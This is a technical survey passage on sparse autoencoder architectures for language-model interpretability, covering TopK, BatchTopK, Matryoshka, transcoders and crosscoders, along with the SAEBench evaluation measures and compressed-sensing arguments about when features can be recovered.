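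On Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU reconstructed better than Gated at a given L0 and at least as well as TopK, a third design. Human raters found all three about equally interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated did. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that Gated autoencoders may already reconstruct nearly as well as a dictionary without such latents can, in which case JumpReLU's lead would partly depend on having them.

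### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, dropped the penalty altogether. Their encoder keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d)), with loss ‖x − x̂‖².

With TopK, L0 equals k, so the researcher can set it directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Solving again for the best activation values, as in the shrinkage test, did not tend to raise TopK's values.

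The drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly k latents, however much or little information it contains. The dictionary also adapts to the k used in training, so allowing a few more latents afterwards improves the reconstruction slightly, but allowing many more makes it much worse. Adding a second loss, computed with 4k latents and weighted by one eighth, fixes this but makes the reconstruction at k slightly worse.

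Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit on active latents to the whole batch instead of to each activation. For a batch of n activations, BatchTopK keeps the n × k highest scores. For example, with k = 2, four latents might score 5, 3, 0.6 and 0.4 on one activation and 1.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on another. TopK keeps 5 and 3 from the first and 1.2 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 3, 1.2 and 0.6, so three latents are active on the first activation and one on the second.

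After training, an activation's code should not depend on which others share its batch. BatchTopK therefore averages the smallest score kept in each batch over many batches and uses the result as a fixed threshold, which turns the encoder into a JumpReLU with the same θ for every latent. A trained BatchTopK autoencoder used a single latent on some activations and more than 80 on others. The low counts came mostly from the beginning-of-text token, where there is little to encode.

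### How reconstruction improves with width

Direct control of L0 let Gao and colleagues vary the number of latents, n, and the number active, k, independently. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, the following formula fitted the error, as a share of the error from always predicting the average activation:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

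The first part shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second does not depend on the dictionary's size. Doubling the number of latents cuts the first part by about 11% at k = 32 and about 14% at k = 128. Going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million at k = 32 lowers the total error from 0.42 to 0.30, and the second part accounts for 0.20 of the error at both sizes. The researchers suggest that the second part may reflect other kinds of structure in the activations, or unstructured noise that no dictionary compresses well.

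Wider dictionaries also take more computation to train. On GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary width, so a dictionary twice as wide needed about 1.6 times as many tokens, and each token took more computation. At the same k, larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

The largest run, in 2024, had 16 million latents. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A common alternative measure compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on that measure, but zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any reconstruction would score well.

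### Nested dictionaries and other structures

When Leask and colleagues doubled the size of a dictionary, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented something new. The others split up what the smaller dictionary already covered, representing it more sparsely.

Sparsity encourages feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on some inputs because a more specific latent covers them. Suppose a model represents the name "Lily" with one direction for female words and another for that name. An autoencoder can reconstruct this representation with two latents, but it needs only one active latent if that latent points along the sum of the two directions. The latent for female words then stops firing on "Lily".

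Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the loss so that general latents keep their job. They put the latents in a fixed order and require several opening stretches of the list to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖², where x̂_m = b_d + f_1 d_1 + … + f_m d_m.

On Gemma-2-2B, m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents are too few to give each name its own latent, so a general latent for female words has to fire on "Lily" to keep their own error low. Later latents can add the detail.

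With 40 latents active on average, the nested dictionary explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for plain BatchTopK. On a test using the first letters of words, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for plain BatchTopK. Training took about 50% longer. As the nested dictionaries grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, they held steady or improved on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same latents will reappear in another training run or at another L0.

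Masked regularisation changes the language model's input text and leaves the autoencoder's design unchanged. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replace 30% of the tokens with "..." before the language model processes them, which breaks up words that usually occur together. They applied this to Matryoshka dictionaries with 4,096 latents. On Gemma-2-2B with 20 active latents, the share of cases free of absorption rose from 90.8% to 94.6%, while explained variance fell from 53.5% to 53.1%. With 80 active latents, masking made absorption slightly worse, so it seems to help mainly when the sparsity limit is tight.

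Other designs change what a dictionary entry can be. If a network places the days of the week around a circle, no single direction captures the circle, and an ordinary dictionary represents it with several seemingly unrelated latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe dictionaries whose units are subspaces (groups of directions) or manifolds (curved sets of points). They also list designs in which a latent can fire only if its parent is on. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds matching pursuit, the step-by-step solver from classical dictionary learning, into an autoencoder to find features that form hierarchies. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends BatchTopK with a timescale for each latent, since some properties of a text last much longer than others. Whether these units are better depends on the shape of the network's features, which is usually unknown.

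### Why reconstruction cannot rank the rules

A useless dictionary can score perfectly on both reconstruction and sparsity. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could spread them densely over the whole space and reproduce any activation with a single latent. Such a dictionary would be an exhaustive list of directions, which dictionary learning is supposed to avoid. Their formula, in which some error remains at any width, therefore cannot hold indefinitely.

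The sparsity rule that reconstructs activations best does not always preserve the model's predictions best. On GPT-2, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on both measures. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better with 16, 32 and 64 active latents, but preserved predictions better only with 16. JumpReLU preserved them better with 32 and 64, despite its larger squared error. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite this mixed result in their survey to argue that reconstruction alone is not enough to rank the rules.

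Their other example uses artificial data with 128 known features, and the number present at once varies. TopK recovered 98.4% of the features at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50. Group Bias Adaptation, which is meant to make latents fire at a range of frequencies, recovered all of them when its range covered the true frequencies and 3.9% when it didn't. Each rule builds in an assumption about how features occur and can fail badly where that assumption is wrong.

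Which autoencoder reconstructs activations better can depend on the coordinates used to measure error. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied the last step of a network, which turns hidden activations into output scores. If that step multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much squared error to the scores as an equal error in the second. They trained autoencoders with and without this scaling on three language models, in 18 combinations of task and sparsity. The autoencoders trained without scaling had lower error in the unscaled coordinates in all 18 combinations, but those trained with it had lower error on the output scores in 17.

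In tests on artificial data, neither choice was better in every case. When the true features lay in the unscaled space, training in that space recovered their directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.50 for training on the scores. When the features lay in the scaled space, training in the unscaled space gave 0.48 and training on the scores gave 0.84.

### Transcoders

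A sparse autoencoder describes an MLP layer's output but not how the layer computed it. Tracing a latent after the layer back to latents before it requires going through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection between them changes with the input. For example, finding that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one sentence does not show whether it would do so in other sentences, or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

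Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the layer with a wide, sparse imitation. A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input x and has to predict the MLP's output:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), TC(x) = W_d f + b_d,

with loss ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

Let d_i be the decoder direction of a latent in one layer's transcoder, and e_j the encoder row of a latent in a later one. The direct contribution of the first to the second is

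f_i(x) × (d_i · e_j).

Only f_i(x) depends on the input. The dot product is computed from the weights alone, so it describes the connection for every input. The same method shows which word fragments activate a latent in the first layer. For one latent in GPT-2, the top fragments were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. Contributions that pass through attention still depend on the input, because the attention pattern does. The dot products also describe the transcoder, so they apply to the original layer only as far as the transcoder imitates it accurately.

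The change does not seem to make latents harder to understand. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable and 38 of 50 from an autoencoder. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a clearer advantage with TopK and an added term:

f(x) = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2.

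The matrix W_skip handles the nearly linear part of the layer, and the latents cover the rest. On Gemma-2-2B, these skip transcoders raised the model's loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for autoencoders trained on the MLP's output. Written descriptions also matched the transcoders' latents better, scoring 84.6% against 80.5% on one automated test and 79.6% against 75.8% on another. Absorption was about the same for both. The researchers left interpreting W_skip to later work, so some of the gain in accuracy comes from a part of the transcoder nobody has explained.

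*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an autoencoder on a model whose MLP output is by design a sparse sum of known directions. The transcoder did better on every measure, with 4 or 16 active latents and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka training. The autoencoder should have had the easier task, since it receives the output it must reproduce and can represent the correct dictionary. The layer's input evidently contains useful information about its features that the output alone does not.

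### Crosscoders

Many features persist through several layers of the residual stream, so autoencoders trained separately on each layer learn the same features repeatedly. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where two features combine into a third over a few layers. Separate dictionaries would need 13 latents to represent them, while an ideal dictionary shared across the layers would need three.

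A crosscoder reads the activations a^l of all the layers l together and reconstructs each of them from one list of latents:

f = ReLU(Σ_l W_e^l a^l + b_e), â^l = W_d^l f + b_d^l.

A crosscoder's loss adds up the squared errors over the layers. Its penalty multiplies each latent's value by the summed lengths of that latent's decoder directions, one per layer. Yun and colleagues had also used one dictionary for all of BERT's layers, but each of their features had the same direction in every layer. A crosscoder lets a feature's direction vary between layers and only requires that the feature be active on the same inputs. This flexibility mattered because most latents' directions drifted substantially from layer to layer.

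On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder achieved a lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents, but it needed about twice the compute to reach a given loss. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that a causal explanation that skips from an early layer to a late one may be simpler than the model's actual computation.

A cross-layer transcoder combines the two ideas. Each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can also trace circuits with a separate transcoder for each layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does this on Qwen-3 models, with 163,840 latents per transcoder.

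The activations can come from more than one model. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots of a model taken during training to track when features appear. When a crosscoder is trained on two different models, a latent whose decoder vector is close to zero for one model may represent something only the other has learned. Researchers comparing models most want to interpret these latents, but Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that they tend to fire often and on unrelated inputs.

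## What makes a feature good and how each criterion is measured

Low reconstruction error isn't enough to make a dictionary good, so researchers also test its latents in other ways. Because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare the latents with, each test checks a property that a good latent should have. The right test depends on what researchers claim about the latents.

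Take a latent that seems to stand for French. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four kinds of claim that people might make about it:

- Recovering: the latent's direction is the one along which the network itself stores French. Researchers can check this directly only where they know the true features, as in artificial data.
- Describing: the words "fires on French text" correctly predict when the latent fires, including on text that nobody used to write the description.
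- Explaining: the network uses this direction in its own computation, for example to make French words more likely to come next.
- Using: the latent helps with some task, such as detecting French or making the model write it.

Meeting one criterion doesn't guarantee meeting the others. A latent that fires on accented letters could detect French fairly well in a collection of French and English texts, but "French" would be the wrong description because the latent would also fire on Portuguese. Usefulness also depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one system that removes language information from text embeddings so that a search matches on meaning, and another that strengthens this information to control which language a model writes in.

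### Capturing information

A dictionary should preserve what the activations contain. The simplest measure is explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²),

where μ is the average activation. The value is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting μ. A high value can hide a costly error. Suppose that 1% of the variance lies along a direction on which the later layers depend heavily. A reconstruction that drops this direction and keeps everything else explains 99% of the variance but may ruin the model's predictions.

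Loss recovered measures the damage to the predictions. A language model's loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the measure as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀),

where H_orig is the loss of the intact model, H* the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ the loss when zeros replace it. Say the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 4.0 with the layer zeroed. Zeroing adds 1.0 to the loss and the reconstruction adds only 0.2, so the autoencoder recovers 80%.

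If zeroing had raised the loss to 13.0, the same reconstruction would have recovered 98%, which is why the measure overstated the quality of the GPT-4 autoencoder. The percentage also doesn't measure the share of features found. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of features, with each further reduction in loss requiring more features than the last, so recovering the last 20% could take far more latents than the first 80%.

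The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so a reconstruction could change the probabilities of all the other tokens relative to each other without affecting it. Researchers detect such changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens with and without the reconstruction and is zero when they are identical. Karvonen and colleagues turn it into a score in the same way, by comparing the divergence that the reconstruction causes with the divergence from zeroing.

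Explained variance and loss recovered don't measure whether individual latents mean anything. As a baseline, Karvonen and colleagues treat all the principal components of the activations as latents. Together, these components reconstruct every activation perfectly, but nearly all of them are active on every input.

Bricken and colleagues hoped to find a single number that would balance accuracy against simplicity. They tried total information, on the idea that the best dictionary minimises the combined information in the autoencoder and the data. More active latents make the code longer but leave smaller errors to describe, so in principle the total is lowest somewhere between the extremes. In practice, total information did not generally track either sparsity or how interpretable the latents seemed. Autoencoders with hundreds of latents active at a time could have lower totals than sparser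 ones because their errors were so small. The researchers dropped the measure and went back to combining several methods: inspecting the latents, checking how often they fired, measuring reconstruction error, and testing on toy models with known answers.

### Sparsity

An explanation of one activation should be short enough to read. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that this requirement is separate from having meaningful latents. Even if every latent matched exactly one concept, nobody could make sense of an activation on which thousands of them fired.

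The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the sum of the latents' firing rates. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents with an L0 of 80, the average latent fires on about one token in 820. Bricken and colleagues plot every latent's firing rate, because the same L0 can come from many latents that rarely fire or from a few that almost always do. They use the plot to see how many latents are alive and how rarely the rarest ones fire.

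L0 counts a barely active latent the same as a very strong one. If one latent has the value 9 and nine others have 0.1, L0 is 10, but the first latent supplies 91% of the total activation. Zhang and Wang call this share the latent's dominance. They found that dictionaries with a lower L0 tended to be dominated more by their most frequent latents. A stricter limit on L0 might therefore split activations into finer parts, or it might only switch off minor latents so that a few large ones supply more of the total, with the same L0 in either case.

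### Interpretability

A good latent should have a description that tells people when it fires. A description such as "French text" can be wrong in two ways, which Bricken and colleagues test separately. Specificity is the share of the tokens the latent fires on that are French, and sensitivity is the share of French tokens that it fires on. If a dataset has 100 French tokens and the latent fires on 50 tokens, 48 of them French, its specificity is 96% and its sensitivity is 48%.

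Bricken and colleagues care more about specificity than sensitivity, since a polysemantic latent would fire on things unrelated to its description. Low sensitivity is often less serious because other latents may cover the missing cases, but anyone using only this latent to detect French text would miss more than half of it.

To measure both properties over millions of tokens, they needed an automatic way of recognising the context. For a string s, they used

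log( P(s | context) / P(s) ),

which is high when s is much more likely in that context than in text overall. For DNA, they treated the context as a random string of the letters A, C, G and T. This works for only a few easily defined contexts, and they give text about fantasy games as one for which it would be hard. The formula can also be wrong where the latent is right. The DNA score rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space, while the latent fired on it.

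**Human ratings.** For most latents, someone has to read examples. Bricken and colleagues' rater first formed a hypothesis about the latent and then scored it out of 14:

- up to 3 points for confidence in the hypothesis
- up to 5 for how well the tokens that activate the latent fit it
- up to 3 for how well the tokens that the latent makes more likely fit it
- up to 3 for how specific the hypothesis is

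The rater could give one point back if the promoted tokens that did not fit had clearly weaker effects than those that did.

The choice of examples matters a great deal because a polysemantic neuron can look clean if one reads only its strongest examples. The researchers therefore divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum into 11 equal intervals and scored the intervals separately. The rater did not know which units were latents and which were neurons, but only one person, a member of the team, scored the 412 intervals from 162 units. People are also quick to see patterns, as when annotators found meaning in random directions of BERT.

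**Automated interpretation.** A dictionary can have millions of latents, so researchers now have language models do most of the reading. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used pipeline. They run the network on 10 million tokens and record where each latent fires. For each latent, they show Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, 40 passages of 32 tokens with the activating tokens marked, and it writes a description. A second step measures how well someone who has only the description could predict the latent's behaviour. There are several ways to do this:

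- Simulation: a model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- Detection: a model reads whole passages and picks out those that activate the latent.
- Fuzzing: a model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the right tokens.
- Surprisal: the score is high if the description raises the probability that a language model gives to activating passages by more than it does for other passages.
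- Embedding: a small model turns the description and the passages into vectors, and the score is high if activating passages lie closer to the description than the others do.

Simulation is the oldest of these scoring methods and cost at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing. The rank correlation with human ratings of 81 descriptions was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, and a little above 0.3 for the other two methods.

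Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. For example, a latent might fire on the word "the" in texts about physics but be described only as "the word 'the'". This description would score well on fuzzing, where the task is to find the right token in a passage, but badly on detection, because almost every passage contains "the".

The examples used to write a description also affect what it can predict. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples tend to be narrow, so they reject non-activating passages well but miss many weaker activations. Descriptions based on examples of all strengths catch more of these but can be too vague. For Paulo and colleagues, a description's sensitivity is the share of activating passages it picks out, and its specificity is the share of other passages it rejects.

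A high detection score may just mean that the test was easy. SAEBench's detection test uses ten random passages for each latent and four chosen because they activate it. If none of the random passages activate the latent, a judge who always answers "no" is right 71% of the time. Random passages are also easy to reject. The description "text about biology" would score well for a latent that fires only on mitochondria, since few random passages are about biology. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend harder negatives, including passages that activate similar latents.

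Sampling at random would create another problem, because the sample could miss a latent's rare activations. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of including neither, so the score usually wouldn't penalize a description that missed one of the two meanings. They also object to averaging the scores of all latents equally, because a small number of latents account for much of the activation. Their measure, DAME, takes this dominance into account. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that details of the procedure account for most of the variation in these scores.

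Some latents are easier to describe by what they do than by when they fire. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. For such latents, they generate text with and without a push along the latent's direction, then measure how much more likely the description is given the text generated with the push. The push must be equally strong in every comparison, because a strong enough push along any direction could make the model repeat a single word, which is very easy to describe.

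### Separating one concept from another

A dictionary is easier to work with if each concept has its own latent, or a few latents that represent only that concept. To test for this, researchers start from concepts they can label.

**k-sparse probing** measures how well a few latents detect a labelled concept. For a concept such as positive sentiment, researchers find the k latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative texts, train a simple classifier on those k values, and test it on new texts. With k = 1, high accuracy means that one latent is almost enough to detect the concept. But as with any probe, the network may not use the information the classifier uses, and the latent may respond to something that only correlates with the concept in the test data. Low accuracy could mean that the concept is spread over many latents or that the model doesn't represent it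 well.

Karvonen and colleagues measure **absorption** with a test based on spelling. They train a probe for each first letter and treat the probe's direction p as the true one. They then find the main latents for the letter by sparse probing, adding a latent only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Each active latent contributes its value times d_i · p along the probe's direction, where d_i is the latent's decoder direction. If the main "starts with S" latent contributes 0.5 on the token "snake" and a latent for snakes contributes 1.5, the absorption score is 1.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.75. They average the scores over all tokens the probe classifies correctly, counting a token as zero if the main latents account for the whole feature. The test covers only absorption of first-letter features, and it relies on the probe having found the right direction.

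**RAVEL** tests whether a change to one fact about a thing leaves the others alone. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, give the example of Paris and Tokyo:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the latents' values at "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the values of the latents chosen for "continent" with those from Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia.
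3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

The Cause score is the share of cases in which the chosen attribute changes to the new value, and the Isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. Replacing nothing gives a Cause score of 0 and an Isolation score of 1, so a Disentangle score of 0.5 is no better than making no change.

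The RAVEL score also depends on how researchers choose the latents to replace. In SAEBench, a training procedure with 7,000 labelled examples picks them, so a good result reflects that search as well as the dictionary. Huang and colleagues note that the model may not represent two attributes separately, in which case no dictionary could score perfectly. Some attributes are also logically connected. If an edit makes the model place Paris in Japan, the Isolation score is higher when the model still places Paris in Europe, although a model that understands geography should now place it in Asia.

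**Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. Researchers train it to tell professors from nurses on a set in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so it picks up gender as well as profession. They then zero the latents most closely connected with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

(A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

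where A_base is the accuracy before zeroing, A_abl the accuracy after it, and A_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the right concept. If these are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, zeroing has closed half the gap and the score is 0.5. In the method on which Karvonen and colleagues based this test, a person chose the latents. They automated the choice.

**Targeted probe perturbation** extends the idea to several classes. Researchers train a probe for each class, such as a profession, and zero the latents most relevant to one class. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted class's probe minus the average drop for the other probes. If the dentist probe's accuracy falls by 0.30 and the others' by 0.02, the result for dentists is 0.28.

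Both tests zero latents instead of pushing them, and Karvonen and colleagues consider zeroing stricter. Pushing a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if many others also carry the concept. Zeroing removes the concept only if the researchers have found nearly all the latents that carry it. But in these tests, classifiers read the edited activations directly, and the language model never runs on them. A high score therefore shows that the latents hold the information separately, but not that the model uses it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) advises against using either score to evaluate autoencoders.

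### Causal effect

To find out whether a network uses a latent, researchers have to change the latent's value while the network runs, either by setting it to zero (ablation) or by raising it (steering). Bricken and colleagues recorded how ablation changed the probability of every later token. They also held a latent at its highest observed value and read what the model wrote. The effect should match the latent's description. For example, ablating a latent for French should make French words less likely where it was active.

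The simplest way to make such an edit is to encode the activation, change one latent, and give the network the decoded result. This introduces an error, because even an unedited reconstruction changes the model's behaviour. In the earlier example, the reconstruction alone raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2. If ablating a latent in the reconstruction gives a loss of 3.25, the increase over the intact model is 0.25, but 0.2 of that comes from the reconstruction and only 0.05 from ablating the latent.

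The solution is to add the reconstruction error back. Write h for the activation, z for the list of latent values, D for the matrix of decoder directions and b for the bias. The reconstruction is b + Dz, and its error is e = h − (b + Dz). If the edited values are z′, the new activation is

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z).

The bias and the error cancel, leaving only the intended change. Suppose the activation is (3, 1), its reconstruction is (2.8, 0.7), and the latent to be ablated has value 2 and direction (1, 0). Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction gives (0.8, 0.7). The error-preserving edit gives (1, 1), which is the original activation minus 2 × (1, 0). If no latents are changed, the error-preserving edit returns the original activation exactly, which is a convenient check on the code.

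Bricken and colleagues ablated latents this way in 2023. SAEBench adds the reconstruction error back for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but not for RAVEL, where doing so often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02.

Even an error-preserving edit can create an activation that the network would never produce on its own, especially if the edit is large. As controls, Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest making an equally large edit in a random direction, using values that the latent takes on real text, and checking whether unrelated behaviour also changes. It is also hard to interpret a latent when editing it has no effect, because the network may compute the same thing in two places and need only one of them.

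A successful edit can still be misleading about how the network works. Lamsiyah and colleagues build a small example from an argument by Makelov and colleagues. A network's activation has three coordinates, and the output is the sum of the second and third. The activation is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first coordinate differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The second affects the output but is zero on both inputs. The third causes the difference in output.

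Copying A's component along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 into B also makes the outputs match. The dot product of v with A's activation, (2, 0, 1), is √2, so B's activation becomes √2 times v, or (1, 1, 0), and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The edit succeeds completely by the usual standard, and a latent that reads along v would also distinguish the two inputs. Yet B's third coordinate hasn't changed. The edit moved a signal from a coordinate that has no effect on the output into one that is normally zero. A researcher could discover the mistake by copying the first and second coordinates separately, since neither alone would change the output.

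A successful intervention on a latent is good evidence that the latent can be used to control the network, but weaker evidence that it explains how the network works. To support an explanation, researchers also need to trace the route from the latent to the output and rule out other routes. The route may not matter if the goal is only control, but side effects still do.

SAEBench includes one test of this practical kind, called unlearning. The test selects latents that fire often on texts about biology and rarely on Wikipedia, then sets them to a negative value whenever they fire. Karvonen and colleagues try many settings, keep those that preserve more than 99% accuracy in unrelated subjects, and report the lowest accuracy on questions about dangerous biology. A low score shows that the edit suppresses the answers, but the knowledge may remain because the edit doesn't change the model's weights.

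### How SAEBench combines the measures

Before SAEBench, most papers on new autoencoder designs reported reconstruction at a given L0 and perhaps one or two other tests that the researchers chose. Karvonen and colleagues combined eight measures in SAEBench and ran it on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. These autoencoders had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000.

| What the measure concerns | Measure | Set-up |
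|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered, reported with L0 | 3,200 passages of 128 tokens |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretation by detection | 1,000 latents per dictionary |
| Detecting concepts | k-sparse probing | 35 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with k = 1 |
| Detecting concepts | Absorption | First letters of the tokens in the vocabulary |
| Separating concepts | RAVEL | Cities and Nobel laureates, three attributes each |
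| Separating concepts | Spurious correlation removal | Gender or sentiment as the unwanted signal, mainly 20 latents zeroed |
| Separating concepts | Targeted probe perturbation | Professions and product types, mainly 20 latents zeroed |
| Separating concepts | Unlearning | Biology questions against four other subjects |

No dictionary scores best on every criterion, and some of the trade-offs are systematic. Raising L0, the number of active latents, improves reconstruction, reduces absorption, and raises the scores for RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation, both of which were best above an L0 of 400. A lower L0 often makes each latent easier for a person to understand. Scores for sparse probing and spurious correlation removal are sometimes best in between. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They suspect that a very low L0 forces the autoencoder to pack several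 concepts into one latent, which would explain why scores on the tests of separation improve at a higher L0.

The number of latents creates another conflict. Larger dictionaries generally recover more of the loss and have latents that are easier to describe, but for most designs they also have more absorption and do worse at removing spurious correlations. Feature splitting is a plausible reason. If a small dictionary has one latent for gender and a large one has thirty, zeroing twenty latents could remove the concept from the first but leave part of it in the second. But zeroing more latents did not remove the pattern, so the fixed number of latents zeroed is not the whole explanation.

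Zhang and Wang want a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, which helps explain why dictionary size is a problem. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts must omit some concepts or combine several in one latent. If it has more latents than concepts, some latents must be dead or duplicate others. Only one size would avoid all of these faults, and nobody knows what it is for a real layer. It would also depend on how finely one divides concepts, such as whether "the" in physics counts as a separate concept.

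The choice of design involves similar trade-offs. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight measures at ordinary levels of sparsity, although TopK and BatchTopK reconstructed activations better. Plain ReLU autoencoders recovered the least loss of any design, but large ones with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probes. Ranking by reconstruction alone would therefore undervalue both designs for some purposes. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the measures into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and users have different priorities.

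The suite also leaves most of a dictionary unexamined. With k = 1, 35 probing tasks can involve at most 35 latents, about one in 1,900 of the latents in a dictionary of 65,536. Like probes, the tests that use labels miss any concept that nobody has labelled. They also depend on the model representing the labelled concepts well. Matryoshka's advantage at removing spurious correlations in Gemma-2-2B did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model's representations of concepts like professions are too weak for the test to work.

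## Mathematical arguments about when features can be recovered

If a network's activations are sparse sums of feature directions, they usually contain enough information to work out which features are present, but a standard autoencoder's encoder can't extract all of it. Several researchers doubt that activations have this form.

### Recovering a long vector from a short one

Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation of M numbers is y = Φz, where the N columns of Φ are the feature directions and z lists their strengths. If N is larger than M, infinitely many lists z give the same y. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives conditions under which only one of them is sparse.

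Suppose two different lists, each with at most K non-zero entries, gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most 2K non-zero entries, and Φ would map it to zero. Some set of at most 2K directions would therefore be linearly dependent. If no such set exists, the sparse list is unique. Directions that meet this condition can be chosen whenever M is at least 2K, however large N is.

Real activations are noisy, so directions that nearly cancel also cause trouble. The usual safeguard is the restricted isometry property, which requires that

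(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Φz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most k non-zero entries. In other words, any k of the directions are close to perpendicular. If this holds for k = 2K, two K-sparse lists that both reconstruct an activation to within ε can differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

Random directions very probably have this property once M exceeds a constant times K ln(N/K). If the constant were 1, Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would be enough for about 280 features to be active at once out of a million, or about 210 out of ten million. A different constant would change both figures, but the total number of features matters much less than the number active together.

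A guarantee that covers the worst case is far stricter. Let μ be the largest cosine between any two directions, ignoring its sign, and suppose K features are present, the strongest at strength 1. The activation's dot product with the strongest feature's direction is at least 1 − (K − 1)μ, because each of the others can subtract at most μ. Its dot product with the direction of an absent feature is at most Kμ. The best match is therefore a feature that is really present if

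μ < 1/(2K − 1).

After matching pursuit subtracts that match, the remainder is still a sum of the same K directions, so the argument applies to the next step too. The ten billion directions counted earlier, with cosines of up to 0.2, meet this condition only up to K = 2. But most pairs of them overlap far less, so most activations are much easier to decompose than the worst case.

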